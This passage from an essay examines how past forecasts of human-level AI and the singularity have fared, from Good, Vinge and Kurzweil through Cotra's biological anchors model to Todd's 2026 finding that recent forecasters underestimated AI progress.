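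| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by 2033 | Under 50%, given in 2008 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Self-improving AI becomes superintelligent in 2020 | "Most realistic estimate" | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | A bet, made in 2002 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | None | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI by 2028 | 50% | Open |
| Hut, 1997 | No computer beats people at Go for perhaps 100 years | None | Wrong by 2016 |
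| Kapor, 2002 | No computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | A bet | Open |
| Aaronson, 2009 | Human-level AI perhaps thousands of years away | Very unsure | He calls it a mistake |
| Allen, 2011 | No singularity by 2045 | None | Open |

The table leaves out predicted dates for hardware parity, most of which held up. The ten enthusiasts' forecasts ranged from 17 to 50 years ahead, with a median of just over 30, if Vinge's counts as 30 years and Legg's as 17.

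Platt joked that the wait never gets shorter. If that is true of a group of forecasts, it is a good reason to distrust them, because people who were learning from events should see the date get closer. Kurzweil and Legg pass this test. Kurzweil still predicted 2029 in his 2024 book, and in 2023 Legg still gave even odds for 2028.

A forecast can also become less credible before its deadline passes. Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 5% chance before 2005 and another 5% after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years between. He would then have given superhuman intelligence an 81% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Its absence, to which he would have given a 19% chance, counts mildly against his forecast but is far from refuting it. A similar interpolation of Legg's forecast gives human-level AI about a 42% chance of arriving by now, so its absence is unsurprising.

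We also can't tell from Good's one failed forecast whether he was badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events he calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, which means about four in ten don't happen. Good made only one forecast of this kind, at slightly better than even odds.

### Studies of past forecasts

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute made the best-known attempt to study such forecasts as a group. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast, which is somewhat sooner than Platt's thirty years but much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of the tendency, proposed in a popular theory, for forecasters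 to place AI just before their own deaths.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI looked like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their more general argument doesn't depend on that result. They argued that people become good at judgments when they make many of them and quickly learn which were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to learn whether that one prediction was right.

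Kurzweil made enough short-range forecasts for us to measure his accuracy. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong then recruited volunteers to grade the 2009 forecasts independently, and they found about as many wrong as right. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who judged more than half of the 105 statements to be plainly false.

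Kurzweil graded himself generously, which explains part of the gap between 86% and a half. Vague wording also lets people honestly disagree about whether a forecast came true. Scoring on a fixed date treats a forecast that comes true late the same as one that never does. For example, Kurzweil expected people to begin using automated personalities as teachers and companions by 2019. Millions now do, but the software only became good enough a few years later.

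Both sets of forecasts came from the same man, book and method, but those for 2019 were considerably less accurate than those for 2009 because they looked ten years further ahead. This is a reason to be wary of anyone's thirty-year forecasts.

### What five correct forecasts are worth

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in a comment on Aaronson's post that some of Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to him to rest on little more than the idea that, because some things grow exponentially, the thing being forecast will too. But he said that Kurzweil's record was better than his own, and that over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side.

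How far he should lean depends on how many separate things Kurzweil got right. Suppose that one forecaster in ten has real insight and is right 80% of the time, while the other nine do no better than tossing a coin. One of the ten then makes five correct forecasts in a row. If the five were independent, insight makes this record more likely by a factor of:

0.8^5 ÷ 0.5^5 ≈ 10.5

The odds of insight rise from 1 to 9 to 10.5 to 9, which is a probability of 54%.

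Suppose the five forecasts were that computers would transcribe speech, recognise faces, translate news articles, steer cars on motorways and win at Go. All five might depend on computing power continuing to get cheaper. If either all of them come true or all of them fail, they count as one correct forecast, and the factor is only 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The middle row of the table assumes a 50% chance that the five share one cause, and otherwise treats them as independent.

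| Relation between the five forecasts | Factor | Probability of insight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.5 | 54% |
| Even chance of a shared cause | 2.1 | 19% |
| All depend on one cause | 1.6 | 15% |

Even in the middle case, five correct forecasts in a row raise the probability that Kurzweil is right about 2045 from 10% to only 19%. Forecasts that could have failed even though computers kept getting cheaper would therefore be better evidence.

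If human-level AI in the strict sense arrives in 2028, Vinge, Legg and Kurzweil will all look right. But Vinge and Bostrom both used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Legg had read Kurzweil, and all of them were extrapolating the same hardware trend. The three correct forecasts would therefore count as one success, or perhaps slightly more.

Good forecasting records look better than they should because successful forecasts are more likely to be published and remembered. If 320 people with no insight each make five independent coin-toss forecasts, about ten of them will get all five right. Those ten will get published, and few people will remember the other 310. Some failures are remembered for other reasons. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People still quote him because he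 was famous, but a less eminent researcher who gave the same date has probably been forgotten. A collection like the one Armstrong and Sotala used helps because it includes failed forecasts, though only those that were published and later found.

### Inputs, conditions and routes

Bostrom's 1998 paper is easier to learn from than most because he forecast several things separately. He gave one range of dates for when the hardware would exist and another, up to ten years later, for when AI researchers would have it. He made what he called a wild guess about neuroscience, and he argued that funding would follow because every step towards better AI would pay for itself. The hardware dates and the funding argument held up, and the neuroscience turned out not to matter. If he had given only a single date for superintelligence, readers could have judged it right or wrong in 2033 but couldn't have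 checked each of these parts.

Making a separate forecast for each step of an argument also reveals weak steps early. By 2008 the hardware had arrived on schedule, but Bostrom had seen no major breakthrough in AI, and he could say how much that lowered his confidence. Good, by contrast, had given his readers nothing they could check before 2000.

As signs that the singularity was approaching, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, a small elite to do the truly productive work, and technological unemployment to finally arrive. Machines have begun to do high-level work, but mass unemployment has not followed. Either it will come later than he thought, or machines can become very capable without causing it.

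Conditional forecasts are a further improvement because they can be right or wrong whatever the date. Shulman and Sandberg made one when they claimed that late AI would mean a sudden takeoff. Vinge made another when he wrote that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s if single neurons computed far more than people believed. But if the condition never occurs, nobody can grade the forecast, and a writer who makes only forecasts of this sort risks nothing. Legg's condition about wars and disasters is a better model because it is nearly always met.

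Even if Kurzweil's 2029 date proves accurate, he was probably wrong that reverse-engineering the brain would be the route. Legg said in a 2023 interview that he based his date on expecting computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make learning methods that could use them increasingly valuable. That is close to what happened. He was describing his reasoning in hindsight, so his account deserves somewhat less weight, but if human-level AI arrives around 2028, his forecast will deserve more credit than Kurzweil's.

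### The old method revived

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave Moravec's approach its most careful update in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Her quantitative model, usually called "biological anchors", starts from the computing power of the brain and estimates how much computation it would take to *train* a neural network that does as much work. That amount falls each year as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. In the model, AI becomes feasible when a developer can afford the computation needed for training. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the model for general readers in *Biological Anchors*.

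Cotra's forecast corrected two faults in the older hardware argument, which had left out the computation needed for training and the growth of budgets. She was also open about her uncertainty, and took a weighted average of estimates based on several anchors. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. Another was the total computation performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history, almost all of which belonged to tiny worms called nematodes. Her estimates between these extremes depended on whether the AI would have to learn from tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years.

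She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If people used it wherever it was profitable, the economy would grow 20% to 30% a year. Her median date was around 2050.

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach of forecasting AI from the brain's computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, so a brain's total is almost no guide to how much an AI will need. He argued that the amount depends on what researchers know, which keeps changing and can't be plotted on a graph. He expected them to find a method that needs less computation long before 2050. He also noted that a 2020 report put AI thirty years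 away, which fits Platt's observation that AI forecasts tend to do so whenever they are made.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had found but still considered the method useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive.

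Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

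A constant-rate calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that in 2020 human-level AI required 10^12 times as much effective computation as developers were using. The wait is 12 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years

The first rate gives a date in the early 2040s and the second a date in the early 2030s. Cotra's own date was later because her model was more complicated than this calculation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates. An error in the anchor matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true requirement were a thousand times as large, the wait at the faster rate would grow by only about three years.

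Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implied that algorithms became about 68% more efficient each year. She lowered that rate because transformative AI seemed harder for researchers to optimise. Later research found that efficiency improves fastest on hard, new tasks. The anonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out at the time that the results of such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and that her figure for algorithms was based on a single paper.

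When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, it gave about 2030. This only partly vindicates the model, because he chose the inputs after seeing what had happened. At least one person who put his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet early on also got about 2030. If the same model yields 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, the inputs mostly determine the forecast.

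The record since 2020 does count against the anchor based on how much computation a brain performs while growing up. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, and Grok 4 can't replace people in most jobs. Present methods clearly need far more computation than a growing child does, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about different uses of computation.

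Yudkowsky was also right that 2050 was probably too late, but so far the reason has been different from the one he stressed. Alexander argues that researchers have kept scaling up neural networks without needing a fundamentally new approach. Critics reply that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and that they caused much of the acceleration since 2024. That seems partly right. Reasoning models did change how much capability a given amount of training could produce, but they are still large neural networks trained on a lot of data.

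The revival was worth attempting for its treatment of inputs. Cotra argued in 2020 that spending and computation would drive AI progress, when many experts still doubted it. The revival's dates held up much worse, since it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Karnofsky's defence works for the upper limit, which gave people a reason to take AI seriously within this century, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. The 2020 forecast is still unresolved under her original economic definition, and someone who expects slow economic change could reasonably keep it.

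### Why uncertainty is no reason to expect nothing

Aaronson reflected on the opposite mistake. In 2009 he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but he felt he had no idea when it would come. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent".

Taken literally, that forecast implies a surprisingly high chance of human-level AI arriving soon. If he had thought the wait equally likely to be 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, he would have given it a 25% chance within ten years and a 31% chance by 2026. Few people who say that AI might take thousands of years act as if it had a one-in-four chance of arriving within ten.

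Aaronson thinks he went wrong by demanding proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay as they were. He believes many people made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. In his defence, he notes that Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from a key insight rather than from scaling neural networks, and that Kurzweil's dates were too precise to suggest a sound method. He still knows of no principle he could have used to predict what was coming.

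Experts in the relevant theory were no better at predicting this progress. Misha Belkin, who studies why machine learning works, said that the theory of 2010 seemed to rule it out with any method then in sight. In 2014 Aaronson wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet. He assumed that the experts must have a good reason, which was a sensible default but turned out to be wrong.

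The remedy is to write down probabilities for both the near and the far future. Someone who in 2009 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years could have remained very sceptical and still had reason to watch neural networks closely.

### Recent forecasters expected too little

Forecasters of the mid-2020s gave probabilities, used agreed tests and had years of data on AI progress, yet most still expected progress to be slower than it was. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public did worst, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

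Todd included his own forecasts, mostly from August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
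| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd points to OpenAI's solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes fluid-flow problem, published in September 2026. Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

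He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. An improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% on a test is more likely to take a model at 10% to 20% than to 12%.

Most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so their misses are correlated. A forecaster who got that one question wrong would have predicted nearly everything too late. The misses are therefore strong evidence that people underestimated this acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

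Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable trends in their detailed scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue by September 2026, and Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

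Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which the early enthusiasts would have found odd.

Todd's results support the early writers' view of where AI was heading far more than their dates. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg believed that growing computing power would bring very capable machines within decades, and they were much closer to the truth than the many respected scientists who then thought centuries more likely. But Todd tested forecasts made only a year or two ahead, from measured trends in working systems. An underestimate of a mathematics score in 2025 is very weak evidence about whether Kurzweil was right to pick 2045 from a graph of computer prices.

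The errors also went in both directions. Good, Simon and the young Yudkowsky expected AI too soon, while most forecasters of 2025 expected it too late. Someone in 2000 who had learned only from Good's mistake would have added decades to every forecast and been badly unprepared for the 2020s. Learning only from Todd's mistake would now lead a reader to shorten every forecast, including those for robots, the economy and the singularity, where the recent record gives much less reason to do so.
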